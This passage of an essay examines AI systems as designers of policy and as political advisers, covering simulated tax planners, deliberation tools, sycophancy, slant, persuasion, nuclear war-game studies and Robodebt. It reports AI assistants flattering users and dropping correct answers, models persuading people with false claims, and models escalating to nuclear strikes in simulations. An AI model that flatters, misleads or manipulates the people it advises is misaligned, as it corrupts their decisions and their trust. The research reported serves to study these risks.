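Several research teams have nevertheless asked how well a machine could design policy. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Harvard and the software company Salesforce developed the AI Economist, a system whose goals they fixed in advance. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulated a small economy in which four or ten software agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Some agents earned more per house than others. At the start of each tax year, a software planner set the rate for each income bracket, and the revenue went back to the agents in equal shares. Through trial and error, the agents learned to increase their after-tax income without too much work, and the planner learned to increase social welfare.

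The researchers defined social welfare in two ways. One added up the agents' wellbeing with extra weight for those on low incomes, and the other multiplied total income by an index of equality. With four agents, the planner's tax rates produced over 8 per cent more social welfare on the first definition, and over 12 per cent more on the second, than rates from the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula. With ten agents the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent. The planner achieved these gains even though high-earning agents learned to avoid tax by shifting income from one year to another.

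Among the older tax systems, Saez's rates always did better than a simplified US federal income tax under the first definition, but often did worse under the second. The planner could adapt to either definition, but it had no way to determine which was right.

Results from simulated workers may also not carry over to real ones. In the first version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), the AI's tax policy improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent over the alternatives in simulation. When human players replaced the simulated workers, the AI's policy did only about as well as Saez's on that measure, though it did better on one that gave more weight to low earners. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report that the original study arrived at marginal tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level, and up to 80 per cent on lower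 incomes. They doubt that voters would accept such rates.

### A rule that players vote for

A team at DeepMind tried to let the public define success. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used an online game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal amount each, between 2 and 10. The players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them.

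Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of his 10 coins, and the other three players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An egalitarian rule gives everyone 4.4 coins. A libertarian rule gives people 1.6 times what they put in, so the rich player gets 8 and the others get 3.2 each. A "liberal egalitarian" rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that people put in, so the rich player gets about 2.5 and the others get about 5 each.

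Each of the three rules has a weakness. Under the egalitarian rule, players can free-ride on others' contributions, and in the experiments the fund shrank over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back only half of what he put in, so he has little reason to contribute.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then had an AI system search for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. New players tried the AI's rule and one rival, then voted for which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against the egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. It also won 63 per cent against people who had practised for about an hour and earned money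 for each vote. The AI's rule rewarded players for the share of their coins they gave, but returned almost nothing to those who gave less than about half. In the most unequal games it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

Koster and colleagues argue that this method relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective, but they still decided who would vote, which rivals the AI's rule would face, and that a simple majority would be enough. They acknowledge that a majority could use such a method against a minority. In their game the rich player had some protection, because the fund suffered when he stopped contributing. When they tested a rule trained on perfectly rational players, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, the rich one soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. A minority whose contributions nobody needs would not have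 this protection.

They also reject "AI government" and present the method as a way to design policies, which elected representatives would then decide whether to adopt. Tacchetti and colleagues later reduced the researchers' role further with a version that starts from a random rule and needs no human designs to compete against. After about seven cycles of voting and retraining, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong human designs. But they warn that people who know their behaviour will train the system may change it to influence the final policy. Taxpayers would have a stronger reason to do this than players with a few pounds at stake.

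### Looking for common ground

A vote between two finished rules gives people no chance to explain what they want, or to change their minds after hearing someone else. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works with written opinions instead. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system on small groups in Britain, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system simulates an election from these predictions and shows the group the winning drafts. People then criticise the one they like best, and the system revises it.

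In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but weren't professionals. In another set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent over the session. Agreement didn't increase in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. The first drafts gave minority views a weight of 29 per cent, matching the minority's average size, and the revised statements gave them 36 per cent.

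The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly in 2023 with a group of 200 people that resembled the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Nobody can tell from this whether the participants' judgement improved. They heard no expert witnesses, and the machine couldn't check facts, so a group with mistaken opinions could produce a mistaken statement.

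Designers of such a system also have to choose between rules like those in the flood table. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine could be set to favor the statement with the highest total approval, or the one most acceptable to whoever liked it least. Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that adding up approval assumes people's strength of feeling can be compared, and may reward those who overstate theirs. The Habermas Machine therefore combines rankings. Designers could usefully adjust its rule to give minorities more influence, but somebody has to decide how much.

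Critics also question whether a machine should aim for agreement at all. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, worries about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be structured to reach consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine gives people a secondary role. They write to it and never to each other, which *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls a very controlled form of deliberation.

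The flood plans suggest a more practical objection. All three districts might endorse a statement that the council should protect as many people as it can and treat every district fairly. A system that maximises approval would score well by producing that statement, but the council would be no closer to choosing between A, B and C. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement accurately, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Such a statement could help the council understand what divides the districts, but the council would still have to choose a plan.

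It is also unclear how many people would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if it had AI support, especially if they were sceptical about AI. The study didn't test how good the AI's contributions were. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit, because people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however quickly the machine works. It explores delegating this work to AI representatives, but this approach is open to the objection Lechterman raised against Hidalgo's bots, that they would leave out public debate.

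Another approach, described in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), looks for a small set of statements that represents the population proportionally, rather than a single statement. A language model drafts statements and predicts who would agree with them. The basic standard is called justified representation. If 100 residents are to have five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, so if any 20 residents could all agree on some statement, at least one of them must agree with something in the final set. The five most popular statements could fail this test, since all five might be versions of the case for plan A, backed by the same 60 Harbour residents.

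A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), reports that the earlier system produced five statements to represent American opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. The method's guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not only those participants submitted, but it depends on the language model correctly predicting what people would agree with. The method gives the council a fair picture of public opinion instead of a decision, which is probably as much as a system should offer when people want incompatible things.

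### Whose views count, and who measures them

All of these methods require someone to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. Designers can't settle them by asking what society wants, because the answer depends on whom they ask and how they combine the replies. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed ten projects that OpenAI had funded to design public participation in AI. They found that even teams trying to involve the public can leave important choices unstated, since the projects shared several assumptions that they rarely discussed.

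Small changes in who has standing can decide which flood plan wins. Suppose the council leaves Harbour out because many people there own second homes and vote elsewhere. The totals become 6 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C, so C moves from last place to first. An official who favoured C could put it first by excluding Harbour, without falsifying any scores.

Measurement offers similar opportunities. "Should the city protect families from flooding?" will get more support than "Should the city raise taxes to build a wall?", even if both questions are about the same wall. For aggregation, Baum's example is gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to suit themselves. This kind of bias is hard to prove when several options are ethically defensible, because a designer can work out which one leads to the result he wants and then defend it on principle.

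People outside the design team can also interfere by hacking the system, putting pressure on its designers, or changing the population whose values it measures. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees with him, so that nearly all the living people whose values an AI follows share his. Baum argues that the genocide of Indigenous peoples has already introduced a bias of this kind by reducing the number of people who hold their values. If the values of AI systems were ever counted too, someone could outvote everyone else by copying software. Few AI systems of this sort exist outside research, so the more extreme cases are hypothetical, but loaded questions and unfair boundaries are familiar from ordinary politics.

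Baum doesn't consider every such influence bad. The campaign for women's suffrage changed who had standing, and teaching ethics changes what people value. But designers can't separate these cases from propaganda by consulting the combined values of society, because the influence has changed those values. They need a moral standard from somewhere else and have to take responsibility for choosing it.

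### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, hoped to avoid relying on either the designers' values or people's present opinions. In 2004 he proposed that a very capable AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In one of his examples, a man wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew where the diamond was would serve the man's real wish by giving him box B.

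This would solve some of the problems with asking people directly. Harbour's residents might stop wanting plan A if they understood that it would push water into Old Town, and a loaded question wouldn't matter much if the AI could work out what someone would think after seeing through it. But it wouldn't settle who has standing, including whether the AI should extrapolate the wishes of children, foreigners, future generations or animals. If it considered only the living, the wishes of people who have been killed would still be missing.

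The diamond example is also easier than most political questions, because the man's goal stays the same and he is only wrong about a fact. The three districts could know everything about the plans and still rank them as they do now, in which case Arrow's theorem would still apply. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes largely converge. That is a sensible precaution, but it might prevent the AI from acting on the last flood wall. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone would reach the same values after enough reflection, and nobody has found a way to test it.

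Even for one resident, there may be no single answer, because the values she ends up with might depend on whether she hears the best arguments for equality or for liberty first. Choosing the order, or deciding which changes make her wiser rather than just different, requires some of the value judgements that the proposal was supposed to avoid.

She would also struggle to challenge the result. If she said that the AI had misunderstood her, its defenders could answer that she would agree if she knew more, and she couldn't prove them wrong without becoming the better-informed person it had imagined. Baum notes that the proposal would allow an AI to follow people's actual votes, but only "when people are grown enough to handle it". Someone would have to judge when that was, and if the AI did, voters who thought they were ready couldn't overrule it.

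## Algorithms as political advisers

A city can keep a machine from overruling its voters by using it only for advice and making the decisions itself. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine diplomat, doubted that a ruler who made the decisions would always stay in control. In chapters 22 and 23 of *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513, he tells princes how to choose ministers and avoid flatterers. A prince can never trust a minister who thinks more of his own interests than of the prince's, but he can keep a good one honest with honours and money. Flattery is harder to prevent, because the only protection is to let people know that the truth won't offend him, and a prince to whom everyone speaks freely soon loses their respect. Machiavelli therefore advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak the truth, and only about what he asks. The prince should question them about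 everything and then make up his own mind.

Machiavelli thought, however, that advice can't rescue a foolish prince. If the prince has several advisers, they will disagree, and he won't be able to reconcile their views or notice what each wants for himself. He could rely entirely on one very prudent man and rule well for a while, but Machiavelli expected that such a man would soon take the state from him.

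A language model has no use for honours or money, so a prince couldn't buy its loyalty. But the warning about foolish princes still applies, because it doesn't depend on the adviser's ambition. A ruler who can't judge the advice he gets isn't really deciding, even if he signs every order.

### How advice can govern

Advisers influence decisions through the facts they select, the options they offer and the words they supply. A chairman could decide between the three flood plans by choosing the order of the votes, and the official who prepares the council's papers can decide between them by leaving one out. If he drops plan C as impractical, A wins, although C would have beaten it. He doesn't have to vote or write anything false. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger, who advised two American presidents, described a cruder trick where officials offer a president a choice between nuclear war, surrender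 and the existing policy.

Suggested wording can change what people think as well as what they write. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested the next few words and was set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had moved towards it.

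Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, argues that AI could gain a softer but deeper kind of power by shaping what people want and what they think deserves attention. This would undermine attempts to align AI systems with what the people they serve intend or value, because a system that has already shaped those values is partly aligning with itself. The danger is real, but newspapers, churches and schools have always shaped people's values too, so it matters a great deal whether an AI adviser is one influence among many or the main one.

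### The case for AI advice

The political economist Andrew Hall makes an optimistic case in *Building Political Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from Condorcet's view that the printing press made democracy possible by making information easy to obtain. Hall thinks AI can likewise make it easier to find and analyse information. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs and act on them. He accepts that no amount of intelligence will resolve conflicts of values.

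Hall imagines an assistant for citizens that follows council and school board meetings, points out decisions that affect its user, comments on proposed regulations and claims benefits the user has not applied for. Governments could use AI to understand their data, notice problems earlier and hear from more people. He cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that where newspapers covered representatives more closely, Americans knew more about them and the representatives worked harder. He also mentions a congressman who finds Claude invaluable for outlining legislation.

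The argument is most convincing where AI would give ordinary people help that rich people already buy. A property developer, for example, can pay someone to read every planning notice, which a poor tenant can't afford. The evidence about newspapers is less helpful, because a newspaper's readers all get the same report and can discuss it and complain about it, while a chatbot answers each user privately.

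Hall reports failures he found himself. In Japan, models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read the party's website but had little access to established newspapers. When he had an AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. A lobbyist could look for such wording before sending a minister a proposal. Hall treats these as design problems and wants to test AI delegates where mistakes would do little harm. He earns consulting income from Meta and two other companies with interests in technology, though he says his writing is independent of that work.

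### What leaders and ministries use it for

The United Arab Emirates has announced an AI adviser to its cabinet, but most documented uses are more ordinary. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in an interview published on 3 August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion. According to *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025), he asked it what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. UNN, citing The Guardian, reported that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and that his spokesman said he entered no sensitive information. His own account doesn't support headlines saying that he turned to ChatGPT for decisions, and he didn't name any policy that it had changed.

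An American plan would give AI much more of the work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part. According to notes of a meeting, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't need them to be perfect or even very good. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

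One employee recalled that the draft Gemini produced at the demonstration resembled an official notice but seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Another remembered the presenter calling most of a rule's preamble "word salad". That view is worrying because an agency explains its reasons in the preamble, and American courts require those reasons to be the real ones. If Gemini writes the explanation after officials have chosen the policy, the public may get arguments that played no part in the choice. Human officials also write justifications afterwards, but an official who struggles to write one may notice that something is wrong with the rule.

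The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used in a final document. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it has fewer people for this review.

The British government named its AI tools for civil servants Humphrey, after the official in the comedy *Yes Minister* who manages his minister by controlling what he hears. One of the tools, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In May 2025 the government announced its first live use, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government said Consult had found nearly the same themes as officials had. Later that year Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and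 experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Officials can't carefully read 50,000 consultation responses, so they need algorithms to help summarize them. But counting themes suits some responses better than others. Suppose 1,999 residents write about the cost of a flood wall, and one retired engineer writes that it would trap water running off the hill behind it. A summary could report every theme accurately and still leave the council unaware of the engineer's letter, so the tool should pick out unusual responses as well as common ones for someone to read.

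### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants for it in 2023. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and criticised it more if the user claimed to dislike it. When users questioned correct answers, the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the researchers found people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

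Those models are long out of date, but the cause remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, which the company attributed partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. That August OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than 6 per cent of the time in the company's own test, down from 14.5 per cent.

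In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their political views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased. Its one-sided choice of facts caused most of the change in opinions, while its praise mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. A minister who ignores an AI adviser's praise might therefore still be misled by its choice of facts.

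Human advisers have done far worse. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. It took grain from villages based on such reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. The officials were afraid to report the truth. A chatbot has no such fear, and a user can test it in ways that would be hard to try on a human adviser. The minister can present the plan as her own in one conversation and as her opponent's in another, and if the advice changes, she knows not to rely on it.

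Kristersson's question about whether to think the complete opposite partly counters sycophancy because it prompts the model for objections. But a sycophantic model may also argue for the opposite view when asked, whether or not the case for it is strong.

### Political slant

An adviser can also favour one political side no matter who is asking. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. People of both parties tended to see a left-wing slant in the answers, and Republicans saw a stronger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study measured perceived slant, which isn't quite the same as bias, since an accurate answer may favour one party's position.

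Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted advice changes political decisions. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to imagine they were mayors and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants could discuss the budget with a chatbot that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Those who talked to a slanted chatbot shifted their budgets toward its views, even when those views conflicted with their own party's. People who knew more about AI shifted their budgets somewhat less.

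Companies have started to test models for political slant by comparing their answers to paired requests. In November 2025 Anthropic asked models, for example, to argue for and against the same policy, and checked whether the answers were equally good. Scores for even-handedness ranged from 66 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method is sensible, but Anthropic used its own model as the judge. A short test can also miss changes over time. Hall reports that AI agents given repetitive, tedious tasks more often began to express grievances in Marxist terms. He doesn't think they were conscious or rebelling, but such shifts would still be a problem in a political adviser.

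Human advisers are often more slanted than any of these models, and governments deal with this partly by being open about it. British ministers get advice from civil servants, who must be impartial, and from special advisers, whom they openly choose for their politics. A minister could similarly ask one model to argue for a policy and another to argue against it, which may be safer than trusting a single model to be neutral. Letting ministers specify the politics of their only AI adviser would be less safe, because they would probably choose their own.

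### The same adviser everywhere

Suppose 20 towns have to choose flood defences, and the advice each one gets is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If every town has its own engineer and the engineers' mistakes are independent, two towns will get bad advice on average, and almost certainly not all 20. If they all follow the same answer from the same model, the average is still two, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 20 will get bad advice, and otherwise none will. If they all get bad advice, no neighbouring town will have built something different that could show the others their mistake.

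Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem to. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of variety in open-ended writing. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

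Legislators were getting uniform advice before AI. A 2019 investigation by USA Today and two partners found that American state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were copied almost entirely from model texts, many written by companies and lobby groups. More than 2,100 became law. Journalists could trace these bills because the wording matched. Two laws that started from similar conversations with a chatbot might contain the same error in different words, which would make their common source much harder to find.

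Advisers who work together can also come to think too much alike. In 1961 President Kennedy's advisers let the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba go ahead, although some of them privately doubted the plan. The psychologist Irving Janis later used the episode as a leading example of "groupthink". During the Cuban missile crisis the following year, Kennedy split his advisers into groups that criticised each other's plans, and he sometimes stayed away so that they would speak more freely.

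Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with language models. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. This is encouraging evidence for competing AI advisers. But each question had a correct answer in the text, and the models had been told to disagree. If two advisers both overlook the same problem with flood walls, neither may ever mention it in the debate.

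### Persuasion

A persuasive adviser can be dangerous if it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

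| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI for another eight hours and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

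The AI's main advantage seems to have been quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

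In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect from the human persuaders. But a minister may sign an order the same afternoon, so fading protects decisions less than it protects opinions. Applying these results to governments also requires care because the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the AI was instructed to persuade them, which an adviser normally wouldn't be. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, though it was still 5.4 points.

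Hackenburg and colleagues used the limit on length and speed to find out why AI was persuasive, but such limits could also help ministers scrutinise its advice. In August 1940 Winston Churchill asked his officials for shorter reports that set out the main points in crisp paragraphs. A minister who accepted only one page from an AI adviser would have fewer claims to check and more time to think of objections. She might also miss details she needed, so the full evidence should be available to someone whose job is to test it.

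### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have used simulated international crises to study how models advise or act. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run imaginary countries over 14 turns. Most of the models escalated the conflict, often suddenly, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training behaved worst. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China.

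More recent models reason much better but are not clearly more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its 14 appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. All-out nuclear war was rare. It happened three times, twice because the simulation had replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

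GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons and won three quarters of those it played against other models. Payne warns that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. An official who tested the model only in games without a deadline would have got a very misleading impression of it.

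The menu included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. This may be the most worrying result for anyone who wants an AI adviser. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb Cuba, but the crisis ended partly because he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. An adviser that never suggested concessions could make war more likely, even without recommending it.

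Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for recommendations instead of having them play leaders. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times. In crises, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but recommended using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

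When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Two officials could therefore ask the same model the same question, and one could be advised to threaten a nuclear strike while the other was advised not to. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but someone who wanted a particular answer could also keep asking until the model gave it.

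The way officials ask a question can also affect the advice they get. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and two other models about 4 points more often. Models also chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, so it isn't proof of bias.

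Simulations like these can show that a model is inconsistent, or that a small change in the question changes its advice, but not what a government that used the model would do. Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more consistent. Their multiple-choice format also restricted the advice. When they let models reject the listed answers on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Payne's games had winners and losers, which may have made concessions look like defeat. People also take risks in games that they might not take in office. The 1983 American war game Proud Prophet reportedly ended in a massive nuclear exchange, yet no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

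### Keeping a record of the advice

Most of the remedies work only if someone can find out what the adviser was asked and what it answered. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, through a request under Britain's freedom of information law. Without the request, the public would not have known that his questions were harmless. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

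A version of the U.S. Department of Transportation's policy with a blank effective date calls for deleting prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must first move any official records into a separate system. The public usually has at least 30 days to comment on a proposed rule, so the conversation that produced it may be gone by the time anyone objects. If an official had asked Gemini for reasons to weaken a safety standard, that request could be a better explanation of the rule than its preamble.

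Governments often keep officials' advice confidential so that they will speak frankly. A model's frankness doesn't depend on confidentiality, so this reason for secrecy is weaker for AI. But a minister might stop asking questions that reveal what she doesn't know if journalists could read them. A government could publish the conversations behind a proposed rule and keep a minister's background questions private for some years, as long as it didn't delete them.

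## Human review, and errors repeated at scale

A record of what an AI adviser told a minister helps people find mistakes afterwards. Governments more often promise to catch mistakes beforehand by having an official check the machine's output. The public likes this approach, and European law lets people demand human intervention in some automated decisions. But checking is difficult because machines and groups of people make different kinds of mistakes.

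### Fifty mistakes or a thousand

A benefits office that applies one rule to every claim runs the same risk as the 20 towns that followed one model's advice. If 1,000 officials each decide one claim, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong, about 50 decisions will be wrong. If a single rule decides all 1,000 claims, and has a 5 per cent chance of getting them all wrong and otherwise gets them all right, there will be either no wrong decisions or 1,000.

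A faulty rule usually works for most people but fails one group, such as workers whose pay changes from week to week. If 50 of the 1,000 claimants are in that group, the error rate is 5 per cent, the same as the officials'. But someone wronged by one official can ask another to review the case, and the chance that both get it wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. Applying the rule again gives the same 50 people the same wrong answer.

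A shared rule does make mistakes easier to correct. Once someone discovers the mistake, the office can correct every affected case at once, whereas to find 50 unrelated mistakes it would have to recheck all 1,000 decisions. Officials are also less independent than the example assumes, since they share training, manuals and managers. The harm a bad rule does therefore depends largely on how soon someone notices the problem and whether the people in charge then act.

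### Robodebt

The people in charge of Australia's Robodebt scheme kept a bad rule for more than four years. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover benefits the government believed it had overpaid. It used simple arithmetic and no AI. The Department of Human Services compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

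By law, a person's benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 in benefits each fortnight. Averaging spreads her wages over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. If that income is too high to qualify for the benefit, the system calculates that she owes 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, when she owes nothing.

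Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady pay. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, no more than about 10 per cent of recipients with earnings had a stable income, and on some benefits under 3 per cent did.

The department also reversed the burden of proof. Staff had previously examined each file and asked employers for information before deciding that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, and could face a 10 per cent penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to demand those records itself. It didn't do so because the predicted savings depended on doing nearly everything online, with as little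 work by officials as possible, according to extracts from the official inquiry in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

Officials had plenty of warning. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes legal advice from 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. The same year, Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Officials then prepared a Cabinet submission that didn't explicitly mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, two departments misled his office.

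People inside the department also saw the mistakes. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and with the head of the department in 2017. A whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that people had already supplied. In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. This was a form of human review, but it left averaging in place. An official could correctly check that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 without correcting the error in the case of the woman who lost her job.

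Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed against them nor changed its rule. Each decision helped only the person who had brought the case, although the reasoning applied to everyone with an averaged debt. The government conceded Deanna Amato's Federal Court case in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

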